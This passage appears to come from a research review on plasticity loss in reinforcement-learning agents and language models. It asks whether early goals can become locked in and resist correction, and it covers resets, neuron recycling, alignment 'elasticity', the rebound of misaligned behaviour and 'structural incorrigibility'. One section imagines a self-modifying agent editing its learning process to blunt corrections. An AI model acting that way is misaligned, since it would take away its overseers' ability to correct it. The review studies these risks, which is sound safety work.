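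One model, for example, could reason either by writing code or in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems and gradually displaced code, although code had been more accurate on Minerva.

To counter this, Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and penalized it for forgetting the base model's responses. The 7-billion-parameter model then solved 30.4% of Minerva problems with one attempt and 71.7% with 256. The method prevented narrowing in a new training run, so the result doesn't show whether a model that has already narrowed can recover.

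### Overconfidence and damaged features

A language model may fail to improve because it no longer samples alternative responses, or because its weights no longer respond well to training. In the first case, the problem is in the output probabilities. A model that gives the right response a probability of 0.001 will rarely produce it and be rewarded, even though the features inside the network could still be healthy.

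Supervised training on new material can distinguish overconfidence from damaged features. An overconfident model with undamaged features should learn quickly once it sees correct answers, while a model with damaged features should struggle even then. The Vietnamese test supplied the correct next token every time, so lack of exploration can't explain that decline. The narrowing that Nguyen and colleagues found comes mostly from poor exploration, and interference between problems makes it worse.

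The 32-pass model of Liu and colleagues shows signs of both problems. Its low entropy would limit exploration. But low entropy alone tends to make gradients small, because the model nearly always samples tokens that already had high probability, so its large gradients suggest a further problem inside the network, such as steep curvature. Rejuvenation changes the weights and the output probabilities together, so we can't tell from its success which problem mattered more.

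All of these results measure capability, such as how well a model learns a language, solves problems or completes tasks, not what it favors. For example, a model that has switched from code to ordinary language still has the goal of getting the right answer.

### Elasticity

Researchers studying language models' values mostly measure whether the models refuse harmful requests or which action they choose in a written scenario. These measurements are closer to evidence about goals, though a refusal might reflect only a learned style of answering.

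Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that aligned models tend to revert to the behavior they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. They treat a model as a compressed record of all its training data. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset gets worse by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

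$$\Delta_i \propto \frac{1}{|D_i|}$$

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the same disturbance harms alignment 10,000 times as much. The derivation assumes a particular distribution of responses in the data, which Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation.

In the experiments, two models were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety declined faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their original behavior. Tests with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

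A separate test compared training a model toward a later stage of fine-tuning with training it back toward an earlier one. Training it back gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but sometimes only barely (0.1719 compared with 0.1721). The target texts also differed between the two directions, so part of the difference in loss could reflect how predictable each text was.

Elasticity differs from plasticity loss because an elastic model still changes its behavior easily, as when a few hundred examples make it unsafe. A correction may be just as easy to undo. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some examples undo corrections more than others, particularly those where the new answer differs most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

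Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that bad behavior rebounds too. After fine-tuning had made their models broadly misaligned, a few steps of training on benign responses removed most of the misbehavior. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull on a model that gives aligned responses with probability S is

$$F = -S\,c_{+} + (1 - S)\,c_{-}$$

where c₊ and c₋ measure how concentrated the model's aligned and misaligned responses are. With both at 0.5, the pull is −0.4 when S is 0.9 and +0.4 when S is 0.1, so it opposes whichever behavior dominates. If the aligned responses are more uniform, with c₊ at 0.8, the first figure becomes −0.67. In line with this, models that had learned to refuse from a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals.

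Huang and colleagues also found that early training can have effects that last after it is reversed. They trained models toward one behavior for different lengths of time, reversed that training until all the models scored about the same as before, and then repeated the original training. Models with a longer first stage relearned the behavior faster. The same happened with misaligned behavior, which returned within a few steps. This falls short of goal persistence, because the old tendency no longer guided what the models did after the reversal, but a model that looks fully corrected can still relearn misaligned behavior faster.

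These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may preserve more of a model's earlier behavior. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research showing that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses favors solutions close to the base model. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models with GRPO, either on general prompts alone or with safety prompts mixed in. Leaving out the safety prompts lowered final safety by 13.2 points in the ordinary model, but by only 1.4 points in a model given safety training late in pretraining.

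However, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that small amounts of conflicting data can override motivations instilled at that stage. The two results are compatible because conflicting data push a model to change, while general prompts did not push the first model to abandon its safe behavior. The second stage of maze training likewise did not push agents to stop valuing diamonds.

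### Does earlier safety training last longer?

If language models kept whatever they learned first, safety training would work best at the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens of text. Their safety data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusals. They introduced these data at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or not at all. Until then, each model saw only text already rated safe.

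With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when safety data began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After further fine-tuning on harmless math problems, which can erode refusals, starting at around 20% worked best. Starting at the beginning was better only with a decoding method that discards continuations the model associates with harmful content. Starting earlier also meant more safety data in total, so timing and quantity changed together, but the models with the most safety data weren't consistently the safest.

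Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text in which about 1% was synthetic documents describing AI systems that behave well or badly. In written scenarios with two possible actions, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned one 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates were 34% and 9%.

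This is good evidence that tendencies from pretraining can last, but not that the earliest ones are the most persistent. Without that prompt, the fully trained model chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when the good examples appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when they appeared only in the final 1%. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

The results for bad examples fit early lock-in even less well. When bad examples appeared throughout pretraining, they raised the base model's misalignment from 45% to 51%, but after later training that model was less misaligned than the ordinary one. They caused a lasting increase only when Tice and colleagues added them late. Neither Tice and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues followed pretraining with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, so its effect on these tendencies is unknown.

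### The lock-in phase hypothesis

*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (Amaral and Aschheim, 2025) proposes that language models on the way to general intelligence will pass from open imitation to a stable identity. Once the identity is stable, a model's refusals and preferences would resist steering, and its internal features would change little under further training. Developers could bring this about deliberately, but it could also happen unplanned as models grow, and might then fix goals that nobody chose.

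Their main behavioral measure is called Refusal Elasticity, although a high score means that the model is less elastic:

$$\text{RE} = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}_s\,|p_s - \bar{p}|$$

Here p_s is the probability that the model refuses under steering prompt s, and p̄ is the average of p_s over the prompts. A model that refuses with probability 0.9 under half of the prompts and 0.1 under the rest scores 0.2. Because the score measures consistency rather than safety, a model that never refuses scores a perfect 1.

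Amaral and Aschheim fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to act as a "Cautious Scientist" and tracked this score. In Gemma-2B, the score rose from about 47% to 64% within 20 training steps, then drifted back toward its starting level by step 75. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it rose from about 17% to over 80%, but the model also added more disclaimers, which may account for part of the rise. The smallest model's refusals peaked, fell sharply and partly recovered. The largest model had only five usable checkpoints.

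The experiments show that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning can change how consistently a model refuses. They don't show lock-in, and in Gemma-2B the change didn't last through the training that caused it. Amaral and Aschheim propose a suitable test, which is to measure how much retraining it takes to reverse a preference and whether that amount jumps after the supposed transition. But in their experiments they never trained a model to give up its new persona.

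## Methods that restore plasticity, and what they do to old behavior

Klein and colleagues count about 50 methods for preserving or restoring plasticity. Some reset part of a network to random weights, while others keep its weights or internal signals in a range where learning is easy. CReLU and Initial Feature Regularization, for example, protect against dead units and collapsed features. Their designers judged these methods mainly by reward. A developer who wants to correct an agent's goal also needs to know how the methods affect behavior the agent has already learned.

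### Resets

The simplest remedy is to reset the network. A full reset replaces all its weights with new random ones. A partial reset replaces only the weights in the last few layers and keeps the earlier layers, which extract features from the input. In the version that Nikishin and colleagues proposed in 2022, the agent resets at regular intervals and immediately resumes training on the same replay buffer.

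"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes an extreme test of how much damage early training can do. An actor-critic agent collected just 100 steps of experience, and its networks were updated 100,000 times on those steps before normal training resumed. After almost a million new steps, the agent still hadn't recovered.

Resets also helped three agents that trained in more ordinary ways:

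| Agent | What each reset replaced | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR (Atari games) | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC (simulated robots) | Everything | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ (simulated robots, from images) | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The scores are averages over the middle half of the runs, and the Atari scores are relative to human play. The gain for SAC is less certain than the others because its confidence intervals with and without resets overlap.

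Each reset makes the agent worse for a while. In a running task that was easy for SAC, the agent recovered within a few thousand steps because it still had its replay buffer. Periodically emptying the buffer hurt performance badly.

### Shrink and perturb

A soft reset, also called shrink and perturb, mixes the old weights with fresh ones instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\psi$$

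Here ψ is a set of freshly drawn random weights. With α at 0.8, an old weight of 2 and a fresh weight of 0.1 give a new weight of 1.62. If α is too high, the network may not regain enough plasticity, and if α is too low, the agent forgets what it knew. Klein and colleagues describe an Atari agent that uses an α of about 0.8 for its feature layers and fully resets the rest, which lets it make up to 16 updates per step of experience. Soft resets also suit PPO, which has no large buffer to relearn from after a full reset.

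### Recycling neurons

Most of a damaged network may still be useful, so some methods replace only the neurons that contribute least. Sokar and colleagues proposed ReDo, which periodically computes every neuron's dormancy score. It gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the recycled neuron doesn't affect the network's output until training changes those outgoing weights.

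On 17 Atari games with one update per step, DQN scored higher with ReDo than with resets or weight decay. ReDo also prevented DQN's performance from collapsing at high replay ratios. Recycling random neurons, or the most active ones, instead of dormant ones made performance collapse.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, replace neurons more gradually. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness to the next layer:

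$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

where h_i is the unit's output and w_ik are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.1 contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A unit with an output of 10 contributes only 0.1 if its outgoing weights add up to 0.01 in size. The dormancy score would rate this second unit as the more active one, although the next layer almost ignores it.

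At each update, the algorithm replaces a tiny fraction of the units, those with the lowest utility. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001, that is about one unit every 200 updates. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it has no utility at first, and the algorithm does not replace it until it has had time to learn.

Continual backpropagation lets a network keep useful knowledge that a full reset would erase. In one test, a network learned to distinguish thousands of pairs of image classes, one pair after another. On the 5,000th pair, a network trained with continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while a fully reset network needed about 125.

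### The changing-friction ant

Dohare and colleagues also tested their algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, which earns reward mainly for moving forward. Every 2 million steps, the friction between its feet and the floor jumped to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00, so the agent had to learn to walk again. The researchers ran each version of PPO 100 times.

Standard PPO did well until the friction first changed, then kept getting worse. Part of the decline came from the oversized updates that Adam's standard settings allow. Tuning Adam to avoid them helped a lot, but performance still declined over later changes. PPO largely kept its plasticity with either L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, or continual backpropagation combined with a weaker L2 penalty.

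Even when the floor's friction stayed constant, standard PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. L2 regularization prevented the collapse only when it was strong, and then the agent got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. With continual backpropagation and a tenth of that L2 penalty, the agent avoided the collapse and kept improving.

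Other methods did less well on the ant task. A version of shrink and perturb that shrinks the weights and adds a little noise at every update was not markedly better than L2 regularization. ReDo with a weak L2 penalty did worse than L2 regularization alone, though Dohare and colleagues call this comparison preliminary.

In October 2026, Grieco and colleagues published 100 new runs that cast doubt on the ranking. The two methods that prevented collapse also best kept σ, the spread of the agent's actions, from shrinking. The original comparison had scored agents while they sampled actions from this spread. When Grieco and colleagues made the trained agents always take their average action, continual backpropagation scored 20% lower than L2 regularization alone. Its apparent advantage may therefore have come from how randomly the agents acted during the test.

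The advantage also doesn't carry over to every agent. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) added continual backpropagation to TD3, an actor-critic method with a replay buffer, and generally found no improvement on simulated robot tasks. It concludes that a lack of stability limited those agents, not a lack of plasticity.

### Plasticity injection

Plasticity injection, which Nikishin and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds fresh weights without changing the agent's predictions at first. It freezes the last layers of the network, called the head, and adds two identical copies of a new random head:

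$$Q(x) = \underbrace{h_{\theta}(x)}_{\text{old, frozen}} + \underbrace{h_{\theta_1}(x)}_{\text{new, trained}} - \underbrace{h_{\theta_2}(x)}_{\text{new, frozen}}$$

The outputs of the two new heads cancel exactly until training changes the first head. That head then learns a correction to the old predictions, starting from fresh weights.

In tests on 57 Atari games, a Double DQN agent usually received one plasticity injection, after 50 million of 200 million frames. Its overall score was 20% higher than with other methods that can restore plasticity partway through training, including resets and shrink-and-perturb. Neither of those two differed significantly from doing nothing. However, each game had only three runs, and the benefit varied greatly between games.

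Injection failed in Juliani and Ash's grid world, and *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* warns that it can hurt the critic's learning in an actor-critic agent. Nikishin and colleagues point out that preserving the old predictions is undesirable if the network's weights have already diverged.

### Pulling weights back and normalizing layers

Other methods act throughout training. L2 regularization pulls every weight toward zero. A variant called L2Init pulls each one toward its initial value instead:

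$$L_{\text{L2Init}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the pull. The initial weights θ₀ can quickly fit new targets, so staying near them should preserve plasticity. If the task pushes hard on a weight, that push outweighs the penalty, while weights that the task doesn't need drift back. The initial value of any particular weight is arbitrary, however. Another variant therefore compares the two sets of weights after sorting them by size, which lets individual weights move far as long as the overall distribution stays similar.

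Layer normalization works on signals instead of weights. For each input, it rescales the preactivations a in a layer using their own mean and variance:

$$a_i \leftarrow \gamma_i\,\frac{a_i - \text{mean}(a)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(a) + \epsilon}} + \beta_i$$

The network learns γ and β, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a layer's four preactivations have drifted to −9, −7, −5 and −3. Every ReLU then outputs zero and passes no gradient back. With γ at 1 and β at 0, normalization changes the preactivations to about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so two of the four units are active again.

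Dohare and colleagues found that online normalization, which uses statistics from many inputs, increased plasticity loss in a network that learned to recognize digits with scrambled pixels. This result doesn't apply directly to layer normalization, which treats each input separately.

### Resets and normalization under noise

Bordne and Biedenkapp compared resets with layer normalization in their October 2026 study of noisy environments. They trained SAC agents on three simulated robot tasks for a million steps, adding random noise to either the agents' observations or their actions. The agents used resets every 200,000 steps, layer normalization, both, or neither. The researchers expected resets to help more as noise increased, because a network that relies too heavily on early experience also gives too much weight to the noise in that experience.

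To measure plasticity, they took the critic's current predictions, shifted each one by a random amount, and trained a copy of the network to fit the results:

$$\text{plasticity} = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

A network that removes 80% of its initial error within the training budget scores 0.8. The targets always lie close to the current predictions, so the initial error stays about the same throughout training and scores from different times are comparable.

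Resets alone beat the other versions on average across the three tasks at all three levels of observation noise, and their advantage grew with the noise. The gains came from the two harder tasks, though in one of these, humanoid walking, all four versions did about equally badly at the highest noise level. With noisy actions, the advantage of resets did not grow with the noise, and combining them with layer normalization worked better than resets alone.

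Surprisingly, adding layer normalization made resets less effective under observation noise. With resets alone, the critic eventually stopped losing plasticity between resets, but with both methods it kept losing some after each reset. Layer normalization mainly prevented the critic's estimates from diverging. Each version had only five runs per setting, and the researchers picked the best replay ratio for each, so small differences between versions may not be reliable.

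### Why general methods often win

Klein and colleagues conclude that general-purpose regularizers often beat specialized methods. To support this, they compare six successful agents and training recipes, each of which combines several methods. Layer normalization appears in four, full resets in three and L2 regularization in two. They recommend starting with layer normalization or spectral normalization (dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value), then trying soft resets.

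One reason may be that general methods address several kinds of damage at once. Layer normalization stabilizes preactivations, limits large gradients and can revive dead units, while ReDo treats only dormant neurons. Researchers don't yet know which of these effects matters most.

The pattern has many exceptions. Layer normalization greatly improves learning in simulated dog control but hurts it on the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World. L2 regularization often interferes with value learning. ReDo works well for DQN on Atari games, but other regularizers work better for PPO. Specialized methods also continue to improve. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, PPO with an optimizer called AdamO kept learning through 20 cycles of four miniature Atari games, while ordinary PPO lost the ability to learn.

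### How stored rewards can bring an old goal back

A reset removes the old goal from the weights it replaces. But the agent then trains on its replay buffer, which may still contain the old rewards.

Suppose the maze agent made 900 trips to the red lamp and 100 to the green one before the correction, and has made 50 trips to each since. A reset network that fits this buffer well predicts the average stored reward for each lamp:

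$$\text{red} = \frac{900}{950} \approx 0.95, \qquad \text{green} = \frac{50}{150} \approx 0.33$$

The agent goes back to the red lamp because its network, with its plasticity fully restored, has relearned the old goal. Each new trip there earns a reward of zero, but if the agent goes only to the red lamp, it will take 1,750 more trips for red's average reward to fall to green's.

This is a prediction, since Nikishin and colleagues never changed the reward in their reset experiments. But their agents recovered quickly, which shows how strongly the buffer determines what a reset agent learns. In other experiments, old data made DreamerV2's reward predictions inaccurate after the reward changed, and replay preserved old behavior in Brennan and colleagues' networks.

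Emptying the buffer would also discard everything else the agent has recorded, so relabeling is often a better option. The developers keep the stored states and actions and recalculate every reward under the corrected rule. The 900 old trips to the red lamp then count against red, and the 100 old trips to the green lamp count in favor of green, so a reset network would prefer green immediately. This works only if the stored data contain enough information to calculate the new reward, and they may not if people judged the agent's behavior as it happened.

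A buffer of limited size also drops old rewards automatically as new experience comes in. DrQ stored only the latest 100,000 steps, so after that many steps under a new rule, no old rewards would remain. Sample Weight Decay would reduce their influence sooner because it replays recent experience more often.

PPO has no replay buffer, so a full reset erases the old goal along with every skill the agent has. Dohare and colleagues note that performance falls back to its starting point. In effect, the developers are training a new agent on the corrected reward. If they reset only the last layers, the old features remain and may interfere with the new task, as they did in Ahn and colleagues' robot-arm experiments.

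Resets may also help an agent correct old behavior by changing what it tries. A maze agent that always stepped west has random preferences after a reset, so it may go east and find the new reward. But if its replay buffer is full of old rewards, it could return to its old habit before it has made many trips east.

### What injection leaves in place

Plasticity injection keeps the old network inside the new one. Suppose the old head values going left at 5 and going right at 2, and both new heads start with outputs of 0.3 and −0.1:

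| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Old head (frozen) | 5 | 2 |
| New head (trained), at first | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| New head (frozen copy) | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Prediction at first | 5 | 2 |
| Corrected value | 0 | 5 |
| Change the trained head must learn | −5 | +3 |

After successful retraining, the trained head outputs −4.7 and 2.9, and the agent goes right. But the frozen head still contains the old preference, and the trained head only cancels it.

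In a state that retraining did not cover, the result depends on how far the learned change carries over. If a fraction g of it does, the values are

$$Q(\text{left}) = 5 - 5g, \qquad Q(\text{right}) = 2 + 3g$$

The agent goes right only if g is greater than 3/8. If a fifth of the change carries over, left is worth 4 and right 2.6, and the agent follows its old preference. Ordinary retraining has the same weakness, since it also starts from the old predictions. (In practice, the layers below the heads keep learning, so the frozen head's output can change somewhat too.)

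Injection also creates a risk that the agent's old predictions will return. If the trained head returns to its starting weights, the two new heads cancel again, leaving only the old predictions. L2Init would pull the trained head toward those weights if developers applied it there. A correction could then fade in situations that the agent no longer trains on.

### How other methods affect unused preferences

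Brown and Young's model of maze preferences offers a way to compare these methods when an agent has no stored rewards. In the earlier example, an agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross. The table shows the model's predictions for this agent if developers apply a method between the two stages. The predictions for soft resets leave out the random part of the new weights.

| Method applied between stages | Final value of diamond | Value of a red diamond (old goal) | Value of a red cross (new goal) |
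|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Plasticity injection | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Soft reset, α = 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Soft reset, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Full reset | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Injection makes no difference here because the new weights learn the same change the old ones would have. A soft reset weakens the diamond preference, but the old goal stays ahead of the new one unless α is below two thirds. Repeating a milder reset also works. After another soft reset with α at 0.8 and more training on the red cross, the red diamond ends at 1.96, just below the new goal.

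In a deep network, shrinking has a stronger effect because it acts on every layer. Without bias terms, shrinking all the weights of a five-layer ReLU network by a factor of 0.8 multiplies its output by 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Action values of 5 and 2 become 1.64 and 0.66. The agent still prefers the same action, so shrinking alone doesn't correct a bad preference, but it leaves a smaller gap for retraining to overcome. It also makes an agent that samples its actions explore more. A policy that steps west with probability 0.9 would do so with probability of about 0.67 after shrinking.

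L2 regularization should gradually weaken unused preferences. In the model, the second stage never pushes the value of diamond up or down, so even a small penalty moves it toward zero. If each update shrinks it by one part in 100,000, it takes about 69,000 updates to fall by half. L2Init should have a similar effect, because the initial weights predate the first goal. In a language model, however, reinforcement learning starts from pretrained weights, so pulling toward those weights, like the blending step in Rejuvenation, would tend to preserve whatever the model learned in pretraining.

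Recycling neurons could remove an old preference by accident. ReDo and continual backpropagation are designed to spare the units that the agent's current behavior depends on. But if a unit responds only to diamonds, and the agent no longer encounters any, its output is zero. Under continual backpropagation, its utility halves about every 69 updates, so it soon becomes a candidate for replacement. A unit that responds to both red objects and diamonds would stay in use and might preserve part of the preference. ReDo would behave similarly if it scored neurons on recent experience, but a buffer full of old mazes would keep the diamond unit active.

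Dohare and colleagues see this focus on current data as a limitation because it lets the network forget useful skills. They suggest a longer-term measure of utility as a possible solution. Such a measure would also protect units that serve an unwanted goal.

Layer normalization does not remove anything the agent has learned. It may help the agent learn the new goal faster, but it adds no pressure to change a preference that does not reduce reward. Distillation is even less suitable for changing such a preference, because it trains a new network to imitate the old one. Some methods use it to restore plasticity without losing skills, but if the old network heads for the red lamp, the new one learns to do so too.

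### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments gave an agent an unwanted goal, applied one of these methods, and then measured whether retraining had corrected the goal. The ant always earned its reward mainly for moving forward, however slippery the floor was. The Atari agents in the tests of ReDo and injection played one game at a time under fixed rules. Bordne and Biedenkapp measured reward and plasticity on tasks whose goals never changed.

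Two earlier studies each did half of what is needed. Ahn and colleagues reset networks between robot-arm tasks, but recorded only how often the arm succeeded. Brown and Young measured what their maze agents preferred after the goal changed, but didn't try to restore plasticity.

Combining the two would be fairly easy. Researchers could train many copies of an agent on the red diamond, apply a different method to each group, retrain all of them on the red cross, and then let each agent choose between the two objects. To test the effect of stored rewards, they could give agents with a replay buffer either the original rewards or relabeled ones. Reward during retraining would not be enough to judge the methods, because in the model the red cross reaches a value of 2 with every method. All the agents would appear equally well corrected until they met a red diamond.

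## Whether plasticity loss amounts to lock-in of goals

The worry that plasticity loss could make an agent's early goals permanent rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Early in training, an agent forms a goal that differs from the intended one but earns about the same reward.
2. Further training wears down the agent's network, so that it learns new things poorly but still performs its current behavior well.
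3. When developers correct the reward, the worn network hardly changes in response.
4. The old goal therefore keeps guiding the agent's choices, however long the developers continue training.

Each of the first three steps has some experimental support, but no experiment has shown all three in the same agent. The last step is the weakest, because a network that learns slowly may still replace its goal eventually.

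### How well each step holds

Unintended goals form easily when training rarely penalizes them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that an agent trained to maximize its average reward may learn a wrong goal if few training situations distinguish that goal from the intended one. For example, if the two goals reward different behavior in only 1% of training mazes, an agent pursuing the wrong one can still be nearly optimal on average. The paper proposes training the agent on the situations where it falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, and proves that this would prevent the problem under idealized training.

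The agent may have more than one goal, however. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances, including the one from the decision point to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. Correcting an agent like this may require only strengthening a goal it already has.

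The second step requires good behavior to mask a poor ability to learn. Sokar and colleagues' agents fit this description, since removing their dormant neurons did not hurt their performance. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) found a subtler case in pairs of identical language models that received the same rewards, though only one model's rewards depended on its answers. That model later learned a new task faster, even in some cases where it started behind the other. The models' answers before the new task did not reveal this advantage, but a linear approximation built from their weights predicted it.

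The clearest support for the third step comes from very simple policies. Many agents keep a score for each action and use the softmax function to turn these scores into probabilities. Suppose a correction gives a new action a reward of 1 and the old action a reward of 0. The average policy-gradient update then raises the new action's score, relative to the old one's, by

$$\Delta = 2\eta\,p\,(1 - p)$$

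where η is the step size and p is the probability of the new action. With a step size of 0.4, an agent that starts with p at 0.001 needs about 1,300 updates before it prefers the new action. If p starts at 0.0001, it needs about 12,500. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a badly initialized policy spent about 8 million updates near a suboptimal choice, in a problem with only one state.

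Noisy rewards do little to change a policy that is already very confident in its actions. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) explains that the usual gradient estimate for such a policy has almost no variance as well as a tiny average. It proposes a different estimator that uses noise in the rewards and errors in the critic to help the policy escape this state.

The argument holds for these policies because their extreme confidence both preserves the old behavior and blocks learning. They have no worn-out hidden layers, so reviving dead neurons would not help, but making the agent act more randomly might.

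Even in this case, the old behavior isn't permanent. The policy that got stuck for 8 million updates was slowly escaping. In Prakash and colleagues' model, too, damage can slow learning without stopping it. A developer who ended retraining early might therefore mistake a slow-changing goal for a locked-in one.

### Structural incorrigibility

Wang and colleagues argue that plasticity loss is a safety failure as well as a performance problem, because a system can stay competent while becoming less correctable. They define structural incorrigibility as a failure in which correction stops working because the agent can no longer learn from it, rather than because the agent resists change, which is how people usually think of incorrigibility.

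Wang and colleagues also distinguish a correction that generalizes from one that the agent absorbs as a "local patch", which changes its behavior only in the cases that the correction covered. Brown and Young's maze agents learned their new goal but still followed the old one elsewhere, so a correction's failure to generalize is not necessarily evidence of plasticity loss. Wang and colleagues' concern is therefore broader than plasticity loss.

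To illustrate their argument, they trained a classifier on a synthetic task. One version stopped at a fixed optimization budget, and another continued to 2.4 times that budget. Both were about 92% accurate on familiar data and 37% accurate on shifted data. The gap between test and training loss, however, grew from 0.030 to 0.058. The researchers then gave three learners the same limited correction and measured the improvement on related examples they had held out:

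| Learner | Optimization | Accuracy after correction | Gain from correction | Gain per unit of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the budget | 2.40 | 0.629 ± 0.044 | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.080 ± 0.052 |
| Just past the budget | 2.56 | 0.627 ± 0.044 | 0.0047 ± 0.0038 | 0.075 ± 0.051 |
| Continued | 5.76 | 0.620 ± 0.041 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 | 0.061 ± 0.039 |

The gain from correction fell by about 12%, and the gain per unit of weight change by 23%. The averages are in the order Wang and colleagues expected, but the gain differs by 0.0006 between the first and last learners, far less than the spread of about 0.004 within each group. The correction also had little effect on any of the learners.

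Wang and colleagues present the study as a toy illustration. It involves no reinforcement learning or goals, and it doesn't compare the learners with a fresh network, so it can't show that plasticity loss locks in a goal. Their main concern is agents that modify themselves. If such an agent found that corrections reduced its reward, it might edit its learning process to make them less effective, whereas ordinary plasticity loss doesn't require any such incentive.

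### Severe damage can erase the old goal

One objection to the lock-in argument is that an agent whose network is too damaged to learn may also stop pursuing its goal. After Moalla and colleagues' PPO agents collapsed, they acted almost at random and had no old goal left to lock in. Developers would also notice such a collapse, whereas the argument concerns an agent that seems to be working well.

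Bordne and Biedenkapp report that plasticity loss and overfitting to early experience tend to cause gradual declines in performance, while unstable value learning causes catastrophic ones. An agent could therefore spend a long time performing well but learning slowly.

Some kinds of damage could also block learning without erasing behavior. Saturated tanh units, for example, can output 1 in the west room and −1 in the east room, which is enough to preserve a preference, while passing almost no gradient to the layers below. But the output layer can still learn from those units, so even this damage may not prevent a simple correction. A layer whose units are all dead, by contrast, carries no information about the agent's situation, so it can't preserve a goal.

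### Goals also persist in networks that learn well

Another objection is that goals often persist for reasons unrelated to plasticity loss. The maze agents kept their old preferences because the second stage of training never penalized those preferences. Researchers can test this more directly in language models by training the same model in several ways and checking whether its old preference survives all of them.

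In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. Among answers that matched either group's majority, the share matching the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99% across the versions. The researchers then tried to bring each version back to an even split.

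A second round of supervised fine-tuning succeeded with all 11 models when between 40% and 60% of the new examples gave the Democratic answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor a chosen answer over a rejected one, preserved more of the old preference. Under DPO, balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most extreme models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. When training included GRPO, some models never reached an even balance with any mixture.

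Supervised fine-tuning could change every one of these models, so their networks had not lost the ability to change. When GRPO failed, it was probably because the model almost always gave the same answer, which left few differences in reward to learn from. A softmax policy has the same problem when it becomes too confident.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found another reason a model's values can persist. For each of 9,453 prompts from two existing preference datasets, they had a language model write one response supporting a position and one opposing it, then trained models to prefer one side. PPO barely changed how often a 3-billion-parameter model supported immigration, whichever side the training favored. DPO raised its support by 0.53 when the training favored supportive responses. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the PPO result to a penalty in its training objective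 for moving away from the starting model, and weakening this penalty allowed larger changes.

These results show that a goal can persist without plasticity loss, but plasticity loss could still make the goal harder to remove. Training that penalizes the old goal should remove it from a network that still learns normally, while a network that has lost plasticity might respond to the same penalties too slowly.

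A preference that replaced an earlier one can also be easier to reverse than one that never changed. In Liu and colleagues' three-stage models, further fine-tuning toward Republican answers flipped 83% of the Democratic answers in models that had originally favored Republicans, compared with 28% in models that had favored Democrats from the start. Plasticity loss would not explain why a correction that worked is easy to undo.

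### Whether a correction needs only the output layer

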